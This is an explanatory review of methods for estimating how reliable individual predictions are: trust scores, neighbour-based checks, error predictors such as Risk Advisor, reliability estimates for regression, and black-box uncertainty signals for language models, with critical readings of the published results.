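The trust score is a ratio of distances, so it doesn't reflect how large they are. Distances of 300 and 50 give a score of 6, as do distances of 3 and 0.5, though the first case may be unlike anything in the training data. The score is therefore mainly useful for detecting ambiguous cases and a badly placed decision boundary. Detecting unfamiliar cases requires a separate density check.

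Jiang and colleagues also prove a theorem relating the trust score to an ideal classifier, which always picks the class with the highest true probability at each point. No other classifier can be right more often. With enough data, a high trust score means the base classifier probably agrees with the ideal classifier, and a low score means it probably disagrees. But agreeing with the ideal classifier doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. Where 60% of cases are red, the ideal classifier predicts "red" and is wrong 40% of the time, and the theorem doesn't show that the score can detect those errors.

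The theorem assumes that one class is more probable than another if the case's distance to the first is less than 1 − γ times its distance to the second, for some margin γ. With γ = 0.2 and unlimited data, a score above 1.25 implies agreement with the ideal classifier, a score below 0.8 implies disagreement, and scores in between imply neither. The result therefore depends largely on the assumption that the chosen distance is a good guide to class.

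The theorem also requires more data as the number of measurements grows. It bounds the error in locating a class's core, and one term in that bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of cases and D the number of measurements. Halving that term takes 2^(2D) times as many cases, which is 16 times as many for two measurements and about a million times as many for ten. Fewer cases are needed if the measurements are so closely related that the data vary in only a few independent ways.

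### When the trust score beats the classifier's own confidence

Jiang and colleagues tested the score on five small tabular datasets with three kinds of classifier. It identified both correct and wrong predictions better than the classifier's confidence did. Its advantage shrank as they trained a digit-recognition network longer and the network became more accurate. On larger image collections, the score gave little or no improvement, and they describe the result on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, as essentially negative.

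Images are hard for distance-based scores because most of their thousands of pixel values are irrelevant to their class. Suppose two cases differ only by 1 on the one measurement that matters, and two others differ only by 0.1 on each of 1,000 measurements that don't. The distance is 1 for the first pair and √(1,000 × 0.1²) ≈ 3.2 for the second. Jiang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by measuring distances between the network's internal activations instead of between pixels, but the choice of layer made little difference. Their approach also requires access to the inside of the model.

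In *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022) compared the trust score with the classifier's confidence on other data. They also tested their own method, a small neural network that learns how to weigh the classifier's probabilities and the new case's similarity to several neighbours in each class. The table gives the AUROC for error detection on three tabular datasets.

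| Data | Base classifier | Own confidence | Trust score | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted printed letters | Logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| | Random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | Neural network | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Satellite images of land | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| | Random forest | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| | Neural network | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
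| Credit-card default | Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| | Random forest | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| | Neural network | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The trust score beat confidence in only three of the nine comparisons. Two of those three used logistic regression, which can draw only straight boundaries, so neighbours can reveal a curve that it missed. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, has already used much of the information that neighbours provide. On credit-card default, the trust score lost with every classifier, which suggests that customers with similar records often behave differently.

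The learned combination did better than both in all nine comparisons, so neighbours add useful information to confidence, even for strong classifiers. But a doctor can't work out the trained network's output by measuring distances, as they can with a trust score. The trust score remains a common baseline for more complex estimators, including the error predictor Risk Advisor.

### Nine estimates for numerical predictions

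Similar methods exist for regression, where a model predicts a number, such as a price, and errors vary in size. *Automatic selection of reliability estimates for individual regression predictions* (Bosnić and Kononenko, 2010) compares nine estimates that work with any regression model. One measures the density of the training data around the new case. Another averages the model's errors on nearby cases, leaving out each case in turn and retraining. Two compare the prediction with the average true value of nearby cases. Four retrain the model on altered data and measure how its predictions change, and the ninth combines two of the others.

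Bosnić and Kononenko tested the nine estimates on 28 datasets with eight kinds of model, for a total of 224 experiments per estimate. They counted an experiment as successful if the estimate had a statistically significant positive correlation with the size of the error. This is a low bar, since with 200 cases a correlation of about 0.14 is enough. The combined estimate did best, succeeding in 54% of experiments. The density estimate did not do especially well with any model. Averaged over estimates and models, the success rate ranged from 81% on one dataset to 1% on another, which had only 20 cases.

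Since no estimate was best everywhere, they calculated all nine on subsets of the labelled cases and picked the one with the highest average correlation with the error. The chosen estimate succeeded in 73% of experiments and never had a significant correlation in the wrong direction. Because this procedure was slow, they ran it on only 15 of the 28 datasets, so the 73% is not directly comparable with the 54%. A faster method, which uses general features such as the number of cases and the model's average error to pick an estimate, succeeded in 57% of experiments on all 28 datasets.

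They also tried both selection methods on 1,035 breast-cancer patients, where the model predicted the time until the cancer returned. Only one of the nine estimates correlated significantly with the error, and both methods picked it. Testing estimates on local data therefore seems a safer way to choose one than relying on reputation, if there are enough labelled cases.

Bosnić and Kononenko point out that reliability estimates that work with any model usually can't be read as probabilities. Each estimate has its own range, unrelated to the range of the errors. A prediction with a value of 4 is less reliable than one with a value of 2, but the values don't show how large either error is likely to be. The trust score has the same limitation.

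### Deaths in intensive care

Nicora and colleagues applied both principles to a random forest that predicted whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. They trained it only on men, to imitate training data that leave out part of the population, and tested it on 2,273 women and 893 men.

Their density check finds border values for each measurement in the training data, then counts how many of the new patient's measurements fall outside them. If 3 of 20 do, the density score is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85. The local fit check calculates the forest's accuracy on the most similar past patients. They count a prediction as reliable only if it passes both checks.

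| | Correctly predicted survival | Correctly predicted death | False alarm | Missed death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 2,658 | 31 | 30 | 447 |
| Judged reliable | 1,416 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Judged unreliable | 1,242 | 23 | 30 | 437 |

The estimator accepted 1,424 predictions, or 45%, and none of them was wrong. Nicora and colleagues state that every error was in the unreliable group, although the last row is ten missed deaths short of the total. For comparison, they tried a score based on the forest's own uncertainty. It accepted 2,139 predictions, of which 129, or 6%, were wrong. The neighbour-based method had the lower error rate, but it accepted about a third fewer predictions, and a stricter uncertainty threshold would probably have reduced the other score's error rate.

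The perfect record is less impressive because the forest barely beat a rule that predicted survival for everybody. The forest made 477 errors, the rule would have made 478, and the forest correctly predicted only 31 of the 478 deaths. Because it nearly always predicted survival, its accuracy on a patient's neighbours was probably close to the share of them who survived. The estimator may therefore have mainly identified patients at low risk of dying, since only 8 of the 1,424 died. A doctor would find that useful, but it is weak evidence that the method can detect errors by a classifier that works well.

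The method also accepted predictions for women almost as often as for men (about 44% versus 47%), even though the forest had never trained on a woman. Perhaps the women's measurements were similar to the men's. The density check could also have missed real differences, because it examines one measurement at a time. A height of 1.90 m and a weight of 45 kg may each be within the training range even if no past patient had both. The advantage of this simple check is that it can give a reason by listing the measurements that were out of range.

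### Replacing the past cases with trained models

Searching for neighbours requires the training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to share with others that use its classifier. *RelAI* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) replaces the data with two trained models. One is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each case, then rebuilds it. It learns to rebuild the training cases accurately, so a large rebuilding error suggests that a new case is unlike them. The other is a *proxy model* for local fit. To train it, developers make artificial cases by adding random noise to real ones, then label each artificial case "reliable" or "unreliable" according to the classifier's accuracy on the nearest training cases. The proxy learns to predict that label. Other hospitals then need only the two models to estimate a prediction's reliability.

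*Evaluation of Predictive Reliability to Foster Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, describes the tests in detail. On artificial data with two measurements, the autoencoder flagged 938 of 1,200 novel cases, or 78%. The test on real data used patients with multiple sclerosis, and a random forest predicted whether their disability would worsen. The 193 training patients had all been diagnosed within 500 days of onset, but 165 of the 202 test patients had waited longer. The researchers removed this delay from the data, so the autoencoder could identify those 165 patients only by their other characteristics.

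It classified 62 patients as reliable and 140 as unreliable. The median delay was 870 days in the first group and 1,476 in the second, and the forest did better on the first. But most of the patients classified as reliable also belonged to the group that was meant to be novel, since three-quarters of them had delays of at least 563 days. The test used only the density principle, so it provides no evidence that the proxy model works on real patients.

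Acceptance also varied with where patients lived. The autoencoder accepted 50 of the 108 patients from towns but only 12 of the 94 from cities and rural areas. It accepted none of the five patients who were not white. The 2025 version again reports higher accuracy among the reliable predictions, and it reports that reliability was associated with sex, residence and eye symptoms. Such differences may be justified if the training data contain few patients like those rejected, but they mean some groups would get automated predictions much less often than others.

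The two models also make the estimator harder to understand. A doctor can no longer look up the similar patients, and cannot tell from a large rebuilding error alone what is unusual about the new patient. Peracchio and colleagues leave explaining unreliable predictions to future work. Removing the data does not guarantee privacy either. The 2024 version cites research showing that large autoencoders can store their training examples.

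### Five methods on the same patients

Most of these methods have been hard to compare because their developers used different data. Correia, Paredes and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Methods for Pointwise Reliability*, tested five of them, not including the trust score, on records from an Indonesian hospital. The base classifier was a logistic regression that predicted whether a patient needed inpatient or outpatient care. They trained it on 3,970 patients, tested it on 442, and repeated the procedure for ten random splits.

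Two of the methods group the training cases into clusters and score a new case by the size of its cluster. A third counts nearby cases of the predicted class and gives the maximum score for nine or more. The fourth adapts a confidence measure designed for users to understand. It gives more weight to closer neighbours and subtracts the support for other classes from the support for the predicted class.

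The fifth combines density and local fit by multiplying three numbers: the count of nearby cases divided by nine, capped at 1; the share of them that belong to the predicted class; and the share for which the classifier makes the same prediction. If a patient has six close neighbours, five of whom belong to the predicted class, and the classifier makes the same prediction for all six, the score is 6/9 × 5/6 × 1 ≈ 0.56.

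Correia and colleagues conclude that the fifth method was best. Its scores were spread over the whole range, and predictions with higher scores were wrong less often. Among predictions of outpatient care, 39% were wrong in the lowest tenth of the scale and 8% in the highest. Among predictions of inpatient care, the error rate fell from 49% to zero, but the highest tenth contained an average of only about one such prediction per split.

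Their published counts also let us compare how well the methods rank predictions. The table combines the highest-scoring bands for each method, averaged over the ten splits.

| Method | Cut-off | Predictions kept, out of 442 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted support minus opposition | 0.2 | 115 | 13% |
| Density and local fit | 0.7 | 117 | 16% |
| Count of same-class neighbours | 0.9 | 134 | 20% |
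| Clustering (DBSCAN) | 0.9 | 64 | 26% |
| Subtractive clustering | 0.9 | 26 | 23% |
| No estimator | none | 442 | 29% |

At nearly the same coverage, the fourth method made slightly fewer errors than the fifth. Correia and colleagues criticise the fourth method for being too strict, because it almost never gives a score above 0.5. Such low scores would confuse somebody who read them as probabilities, but a reject option can use a cut-off of 0.2. The fifth method's scores are not probabilities either, since more than half of the predictions that scored below 0.1 were correct.

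The three weaker methods all ignore opposing evidence near the new case. In the mixed strip, the third method gives the maximum score for "red" to a dot with nine red neighbours and twenty blue ones. Being close to many past cases is little help if they have different classes. The density estimate also did poorly in Bosnić and Kononenko's experiments, although the test patients here came from the same hospital as the training patients, so a density check had few unfamiliar cases to find.

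### What counts as similar?

All of these methods depend on a distance between cases, and even the choice of units can change which cases are neighbours. For example, suppose a patient is 60 and has a creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, of 1.0 mg/dL. One past patient was 61 with a level of 5.0, which indicates serious kidney disease, and another was 66 with a level of 1.0. The straight-line distance is √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.1 to the first and 6 to the second, so the patient with kidney disease counts as more similar. In the other common unit, µmol/L, the levels of 1.0 and 5.0 become about 88 and 442. The distance to the first patient is then about 354, while the distance to the second is still 6, so the second patient counts as more similar.

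Rescaling every measurement to run from 0 to 1 removes the effect of units but introduces other choices. Correia and colleagues did this, coded sex as 0 or 1, and counted patients as neighbours if they were within 0.107 of each other. A man and a woman are at least 1 apart, so they can never be neighbours, however similar their blood tests. Two patients of the same sex can be neighbours despite a ten-year age difference. They can also be neighbours if one has a normal white-cell count of 6 and the other a clearly raised count of 14, because a few extreme values in the data stretch that scale. A doctor might disagree with all three consequences, but can discover them by reading the formula.

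Schulam and Saria object that straight-line distance ignores what the model has learned, since two cases that are far apart on paper may be almost identical to the model. Their method, resampling uncertainty estimation, approximates how much a prediction would change if the model had trained on a different sample of the same data. They show that its squared score is roughly

Σ (error on training case i)² × (similarity of case i to the new case),

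summed over all training cases. Two cases are similar here if the changes to the model's parameters that would alter one prediction would also alter the other. The score is high when the model made large errors on cases that it treats like the new one, so it includes local fit, and Schulam and Saria argue that it reflects density too. It detected inaccurate predictions better than the existing methods they tested. But it needs the model's gradients, so it cannot judge a closed model from outside.

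For images, an estimator can instead measure distance in a representation learned by a separate network, which keeps it outside the classifier. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) tests this on models that classify images by matching them to text. Adding a score for image similarity improved error detection with each of three image networks, and the best network raised AUROC by an average of 4.78% over the strongest alternative. Using a learned representation, Xiong and colleagues also got better results from the trust score than from confidence on two of three image collections, and equal results on the third.

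This improvement doesn't always occur. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared several advanced scores, including some based on a network's intermediate representations, and none consistently beat the classifier's own confidence across its datasets. A representation taken from the base classifier can also reflect the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier has learned to treat a faint tumour as healthy tissue, the nearest scans in its representation may all be healthy and so support the wrong answer.

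Learned distances also make a score harder to explain. When the distance is based on ordinary measurements, a doctor can see that a past patient was two years older and had the same blood pressure, and can object that the comparison left out something important. The doctor can still look at the ten nearest scans under a learned representation, but their distances are calculated from hundreds of unnamed numbers. If the network matched the scans because they came from the same machine, the doctor couldn't tell from the score.

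## How does a second model learn to predict the first one's errors?

An *error predictor* is a second model that learns to predict whether the base classifier is wrong about a given case. Neighbour-based estimators also use past cases, but someone must first define which cases count as similar. An error predictor can learn from the data which measurements matter. If the classifier fails mostly on patients with poor kidney function, for example, the error predictor can learn to use creatinine and ignore height.

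### The recipe

Building and using an error predictor takes four steps:

1. Run the base classifier on labelled cases, preferably ones it did not train on.
2. Mark each prediction as right or wrong.
3. Train a second model to predict the mark from information about the case.
4. Run the second model on each new case. Its output is an estimated probability that the base classifier is wrong.

The second model can learn to predict the classifier's errors without access to the inside of the classifier. König, Hoos and van Rijn (2020), in *Towards Algorithm-Agnostic Uncertainty Estimation*, trace the idea of predicting one model's errors with another to a 2001 method called grading. The second model can be of any type, from a short list of rules to a deep network.

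On the sheet of red and blue dots, suppose the true boundary bends, so that a pocket of blue dots lies on the red side of the classifier's straight line. The classifier gets every dot in the pocket wrong, and a second model that can draw curves will learn to predict errors there. In the mixed strip, right and wrong predictions occur without a pattern, so the second model can do no better than return the average error rate, about 0.5. The far corner has no marks, so the second model extends what it learned from the nearest dots, and if the classifier was right about those, it returns a low probability of error. An error predictor can therefore detect ambiguity and a misplaced line, but it doesn't automatically detect novelty.

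Unlike a trust score, the second model's output is meant to be a probability, and users can check it against labelled cases that neither model was trained on. The second model is often a large network or thousands of decision trees, in which case a doctor may not be able to follow its computation.

### Which errors should it learn from?

The easiest labelled cases to get are often the classifier's own training data, but a flexible classifier makes few errors on them. Suppose it gets 9,990 of 10,000 training cases right, but only 90% of new ones. The second model would see only ten errors and learn an error rate of 0.1%, a hundredth of the true rate. Those ten may also be odd cases, such as mislabelled ones, that are a poor guide to the errors on ordinary patients. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) warn in *DEUP* that error predictors trained this way generally underestimate uncertainty.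 *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) notes that they may fail altogether if the classifier makes few or no errors on its training set.

One solution is a form of cross-validation, which Lahlou and colleagues use when they have no separate labelled data. Developers train a classifier on, say, four-fifths of the data, record its errors on the remaining fifth, and repeat this with other splits. This gives a realistic error for every case, because each error comes from a classifier that didn't train on that case. However, these errors come from substitute classifiers trained on less data, not from the classifier in use. The method also requires rerunning the training procedure, so it won't work for a closed commercial model.

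Labelled cases held out from training show which predictions the classifier itself gets wrong, but a good classifier makes few errors for the second model to learn from. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained a network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and used 1,000 others to fit error predictors. The network was right about 93% of the time, so those 1,000 images yielded only 76 errors. A classifier with 99% accuracy would need about 7,600 labelled cases to yield as many. Choosing the threshold took another 1,000 labelled images.

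With so few errors, it is hard to improve on simple confidence. Gogulapati fitted a logistic regression to the network's highest class probability and the entropy of its class probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread over the classes. The regression's AUROC for error detection was 0.9235, compared with 0.9230 for the highest probability alone. Adding a third input, the distance in the network's internal representation from the image to the average of the predicted class, lowered the AUROC to 0.88. This may be because logistic regression is fitted to match the probability of error rather than to rank the cases. The result comes from one training run on one dataset, but it shows that adding information about a case can make an error predictor worse.

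Training the second model on held-out data can also make it worse at detecting errors. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) introduced ConfidNet, a network that uses the classifier's own training data and learns to predict the probability the classifier gave to the true class, rather than whether the classifier was right. A correct prediction at 0.51 then counts as much closer to an error than one at 0.99, so the network can learn from correct predictions too. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a thesis on the same method, tried training ConfidNet on held-out data instead. Error detection generally got worse, especially on handwritten digits, where the classifier was more than 97% accurate on both sets and the small held-out set contained no more errors than the training set. A larger held-out set would have left less data for training the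 classifier. Held-out data helped slightly on a dataset where accuracy was only about 66%, which fits the idea that the number of errors matters as well as whether they come from held-out data.

### What should the second model receive?

In principle, a case's raw features are enough to predict errors, because a fixed classifier normally gives the same answer whenever it receives the same case. But the second model would then have to infer the classifier's decision boundary from a few hundred cases marked right or wrong. Adding the predicted class or the class scores to its inputs makes this easier. The class scores alone are not enough. With two classes, they add up to 1, so the second model receives only one independent number and can only recalibrate it.

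König and colleagues replace the raw features with four measures of how difficult a case is:

- the share of its nearest neighbours whose class differs from the predicted one
- the share of other classifiers, of many types, that disagree with the prediction
- the likelihood of the predicted class under a simple model that treats the measurements as independent
- the distance to the centre of the nearest cluster of cases, which is meant to detect novelty

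These measures have roughly the same meaning in every dataset, so an error predictor can learn from many datasets at once, which also helps with the shortage of errors. König and colleagues used 45 datasets, training on the marks from 44 and testing on the one left out. The base classifiers were random forests and boosted trees, and the marks came from held-out cases.

| Inputs to the error predictor | Share of errors caught | Share of flagged predictions that were wrong | F1 |
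|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own score | 28% | 74% | 0.38 |
| Four measures | 43% | 75% | 0.54 |
| Both | 49% | 82% | 0.59 |

F1 combines the two percentages into one number, and a perfect error predictor would have an F1 of 1. The four measures alone predicted errors better than the classifier's own score did, so the method should also help with a classifier that returns only labels. When König and colleagues trained a separate error predictor for each dataset, F1 rose only from 0.40 to 0.48, and the neighbour measure alone also reached 0.48. Pooling the datasets therefore seems to account for much of the benefit. The researchers excluded datasets with fewer than five test errors, so the results don't apply to nearly perfect classifiers.

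In *MetaErr*, Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) give the second model only the raw image. It trains on a held-out set and can then flag a likely error before the base network has processed the image. This could save computation when the base network needs a lot of it, though in their image-classification tests the second network, ResNet50, is the larger of the two. They explicitly set interpretability aside, because MetaErr is meant to predict errors, not to explain their causes. Users get a probability but no reason for it, and they can't follow the computation.

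The accuracy figures for MetaErr are not credible. The base network, which Totakura and Chakraborty deliberately made weak, classified 64.08% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If users keep 7,000 predictions, at most 6,408 of them can be correct, so even a perfect ranking gives an accuracy of only 91.54%. MetaErr reached 91.51%, which would make its ranking nearly perfect. Averaging its output with the base network's confidence gave 92.54%, which is impossible. The results on the other two datasets also exceed the limit, and so do some of the results for rival methods. MetaErr's figures therefore can't show how well an error predictor works from raw images alone.

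### Risk Advisor

*Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) presents Risk Advisor, which estimates both the risk of an error and its likely cause. Its second model consists of ten boosted-tree models. Each builds 100 or 1,000 small decision trees one after another, with each new tree correcting the mistakes of the earlier trees. The ten models differ slightly in their results because they start from different random seeds and each tree trains on a random part of the data. Each model takes the features of a case and returns a probability of error, and p is the average of these ten probabilities.

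Risk Advisor then calculates the entropy of p, which measures how uncertain the second model is about whether the classifier has made an error:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The entropy H(p) is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and is highest, at 1, when p is 0.5. Risk Advisor splits H(p) into two parts. The *aleatoric* part, which roughly corresponds to ambiguity, is the average of the ten models' entropies. It is high when each model is unsure, as in the mixed strip. The *epistemic* part, which roughly corresponds to novelty, is the rest of H(p). It is high when the models disagree, which should happen where training data are scarce.

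Suppose all ten models return 0.5 for one patient. The average is 0.5 and its entropy is 1, all of it aleatoric. For another patient, five models return 0.1 and five return 0.9. The average and its entropy are the same, but each model's own entropy is 0.47, so the aleatoric part is 0.47 and the epistemic part is 0.53. Lahoti and colleagues recommend leaving the case to a person when aleatoric uncertainty is high and collecting more training data when epistemic uncertainty is high. They call p itself "model uncertainty" and treat a high value as a reason to use a more flexible classifier.

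They tested the three parts on artificial datasets with known causes of error. When they fitted a straight boundary to two concentric circles, for example, p was high in the regions where the classifier failed. But p is also high where the classes overlap. It should be about 0.5 there, and no classifier, however flexible, could do much better. The split can therefore suggest the wrong remedy. It also explains errors only in general terms, without identifying the measurement that makes a patient difficult. To follow the mechanism, a reader would have to trace a case through at least 1,000 trees.

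On real data, Lahoti and colleagues tested whether the epistemic part could detect cases from groups missing from the training set. It beat both the classifier's confidence and the trust score in 13 of 16 comparisons. On wine data, where the classifiers trained on white wine and the new cases were red, the AUROC for detecting the new group was between 0.81 and 0.91. On census data, where the classifiers trained only on men and the new cases were women, it was between 0.48 and 0.57, close to guessing. One likely reason is that the trees could not use sex to tell the groups apart, because a decision tree can't split on a column that has only one value in the training data.

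Epistemic uncertainty was also useful for choosing new training data. In a heart-disease test, Lahoti and colleagues took the cases where it was highest from a held-out set, added them to the training data, and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on patients from unfamiliar hospitals rose from 0.6 to 0.9 after they added 20% of the held-out set. When they chose cases by confidence or trust score instead, accuracy stayed at about 0.7 even after they added 40%.

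### How well does Risk Advisor detect errors?

Lahoti and colleagues compared Risk Advisor with the trust score and with each classifier's own confidence on nine datasets. They used six families of base classifier in 27 combinations. The table shows the AUROC for error detection in eight of those combinations.

| Data | Base classifier | Own confidence | Trust score | Risk Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
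| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet50 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Handwritten digits | Convolutional network | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Census income | Neural network | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| | Random forest | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Law school | Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Wine, trained on white | Logistic regression | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| | Neural network | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Heart disease, trained on US patients | Random forest | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

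Risk Advisor beat the classifier's own confidence in 23 of the 27 combinations, tied in three and lost in one. It beat the trust score in every combination except logistic regression on wine. Its AUROC was higher than that of the classifier's own confidence by an average of 0.11 for random forests but only 0.03 for neural networks, and most of the improvement for neural networks came from the wine data. The confidence measure for random forests was a specialised uncertainty measure instead of the usual share of votes, so the larger improvement there may partly reflect a weak baseline.

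The error marks came from the base classifier's own training data, which makes the results for random forests more surprising. A forest of fully grown trees usually gets nearly all its training cases right, so the second model should have had few errors to learn from. Lahoti and colleagues do not report how many training errors each classifier made, so it isn't clear what the second model learned from here. Their results show that error marks from training data can work on some data, but anyone applying the method should count the errors first and use held-out cases if there are too few.

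### Why the score can rank a likely error as safe

Risk Advisor's final score is p + H(p), the probability of error plus its entropy. This is a problem because entropy falls once an error becomes more likely than not.

| Probability of error, p | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, H(p) | 0.47 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Score, p + H(p) | 0.57 | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.58 | 1.37 | 1.00 |

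The score peaks when the probability of error, p, is 2/3. A prediction with a 50% chance of error scores 1.50 and ranks as riskier than one with a 90% chance, which scores about 1.37. A hospital that withheld every prediction scoring above 1.4 would withhold the first and use the second. A prediction that is certain to be wrong scores 1, the same as one with about a 23% chance of error.

Below 2/3, the score rises with p, so it ranks predictions in the same order as p. Adding the entropy therefore either leaves the order unchanged or reverses part of it, which can never improve the ranking if p is accurate. No reversal occurs if p never exceeds 2/3, which may be common with a good classifier and could explain why the test results are still strong. Lahoti and colleagues do not report the AUROC for p alone, which is the obvious comparison. The sum also hides the difference between the two patients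 above, since both score 1.50 even though the ten models are all unsure about one and disagree with each other about the other. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that users could weight the parts differently, which would preserve some of that difference.

They base the score on Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. For a problem with K classes, it states that

uncertainty about the true class ≤ H(p) + p × log₂ (K − 1).

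With three classes, log₂ 2 = 1 and the right-hand side is exactly Risk Advisor's score. With ten classes, p should count about 3.2 times as much as with three. With two classes, log₂ 1 = 0, so only H(p) is left. Six of the nine datasets have two classes, so the inequality does not lead to Risk Advisor's score for most of the tests.

Using the correct weight would not solve the problem, because the inequality limits the uncertainty about the true class, not the chance that the prediction is wrong. If a two-class classifier is certain to be wrong about a patient, the true class must be the other one, so the entropy is correctly 0 even though the doctor has received a wrong answer. For deciding which predictions to withhold, p is a better score and easier to understand. The aleatoric and epistemic parts can be reported separately alongside it.

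### Predicting the size of an error

When the base model predicts a number, the second model can learn the size of each error rather than whether the prediction was right. Adomavicius and Wang (2022), in *Improving Reliability Estimation for Individual Numeric Predictions*, use the predicted absolute error as the reliability score. If a model values a house at €300,000 and the second model predicts an error of €20,000, a buyer can understand both numbers because both are in euros. The nine estimates that Bosnić and Kononenko compared have no such common scale. Estimating reliability also becomes an ordinary numerical prediction problem, so developers can use any suitable learning method with any base model.

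Adomavicius and Wang report significant improvements over earlier methods on several real datasets, especially for more complex prediction problems. They describe the score as highly interpretable. Its meaning is clear, but the buyer still can't tell why the predicted error for this house is €20,000. Someone also has to check on new sales that predictions with this score are wrong by about €20,000 on average.

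### When does the output reveal that an input is unfamiliar?

*Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (Bramlage and Curio, 2025) analyses what a second model can learn from the base model's output. The paper covers only numerical predictions, and its second model receives both the input x and the output f(x). The second model needs the input to estimate how noisy the data are at that point. The output can add information about the base model's epistemic uncertainty, but only under certain conditions.

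Let M be the set of outputs that the base model produces for familiar inputs. Bramlage and Curio show that a positive multiple of the distance from the model's output to M is zero for familiar inputs and grows as the output moves away from M. It can therefore serve as a warning, provided that unfamiliar inputs lead to outputs outside M. This is plausible for a model that estimates the depth of every pixel in a photograph of a room. Its output contains thousands of numbers that normally describe walls and floors, so an unfamiliar photograph may produce a pattern of depths that no room would have. A model that predicts a single house price is less likely to produce an output outside M, because an unusual house will often get an ordinary price.

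The second model also has to learn what a suspicious output looks like, which requires varied training examples. Bramlage and Curio trained theirs on about 3,000 indoor photographs, a tenth of the base model's training data, then tested whether it could detect photographs flipped left to right. Its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for an earlier method that uses only the output and 0.97 for an ensemble of five full depth models. Adding blurred and recoloured photographs to the second model's training data greatly improved both outside methods, although neither had trained on flipped images.

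Another experiment tested whether the second model used the base model's output. Bramlage and Curio gave it a clean photograph together with the depth map that the base model had produced from an altered version. They repeated this with four base models, each trained on a different kind of alteration. The second model was worst at detecting the alteration that the base model had trained on, presumably because the base model's output was closer to normal there. Because the photograph was clean, the second model must have detected the alterations from the depth map.

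The same reasoning suggests that a classifier's output will often reveal less. A class label can't show that an input is unfamiliar, because every label also occurs with familiar inputs. Even the class scores may look ordinary, as they do for the dot in the far corner. The second model then has to detect novelty from the input, without any errors on such unfamiliar inputs to learn from. Lahlou and colleagues therefore also give the second model an estimate of how dense the training data are around the case and a measure of how much a set of models disagree about it. In their experiments, which repeatedly retrained the base model on new data, the raw input alone was not enough for reliable estimates.

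## How is reliability estimated for a language model behind an interface?

A large language model, such as GPT or Claude, answers in text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. People can mark an answer to a factual question as right or wrong, so the estimator's job is still to score how likely an answer is to be correct. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Those probabilities could help an estimator, but many companies sell access through an interface that returns only the text. Wang and Zhang (2026) write in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that estimation from outside is then often the only feasible option. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) add in *Pinocchio* that customers may also be unable to retrain such a model.

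Free text also makes answers harder to compare, because the same answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" and "the French capital". Most methods compare answers using an *entailment model*, a smaller neural network that estimates whether one text implies another. They count two answers as the same if each implies the other.

### Four signals

The easiest signal to get is *stated confidence*, the probability the model gives when the user asks how likely its answer is to be correct (e.g. "82%"). This probability tends to be too high. A better method is to prompt the model for several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 100%, including a probability for "none of the above".

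A second signal is *agreement*. The user asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and checks whether the answers match. *Semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and calculates −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of answers in each group. For 20 answers, the entropy is 0 if they all mean the same thing and 1 if they split evenly between two meanings.

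*Stability under rewording* tests whether the model gives the same answer when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. This can expose a wrong answer that the model repeats every time it receives the original wording.

The last signal comes from a second model, which may answer the question itself, judge the first model's answer, or learn from past errors. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) applies this to agents, which are language models that take actions such as editing a database. An agent that nearly always picks the same action gives little variation to measure. A second model therefore reads the situation and the proposed action, and its token probabilities supply the score. Actions with low scores go to a person.

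Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods on four language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the methods, including two versions of one method, on three sets of open-ended questions.

| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence in one answer | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence spread over several candidates | 0.77 |
| The same, averaged over five attempts | 0.83 |
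| Semantic entropy of five answers | 0.76 |
| Agreement of the chosen answer with five others | 0.78 |
| Stability under rewording | 0.78 |

No method was best in every test. With GPT-5-mini, asking the model to spread its confidence over candidate answers took one call and beat all eleven scores based on repetition or rewording, on all three sets of questions. With the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the best of those eleven did at least as well as the single call. The comparison is slightly uneven because each way of asking produces somewhat different answers. Still, it suggests users of a strong model should try a better prompt before requesting more answers.

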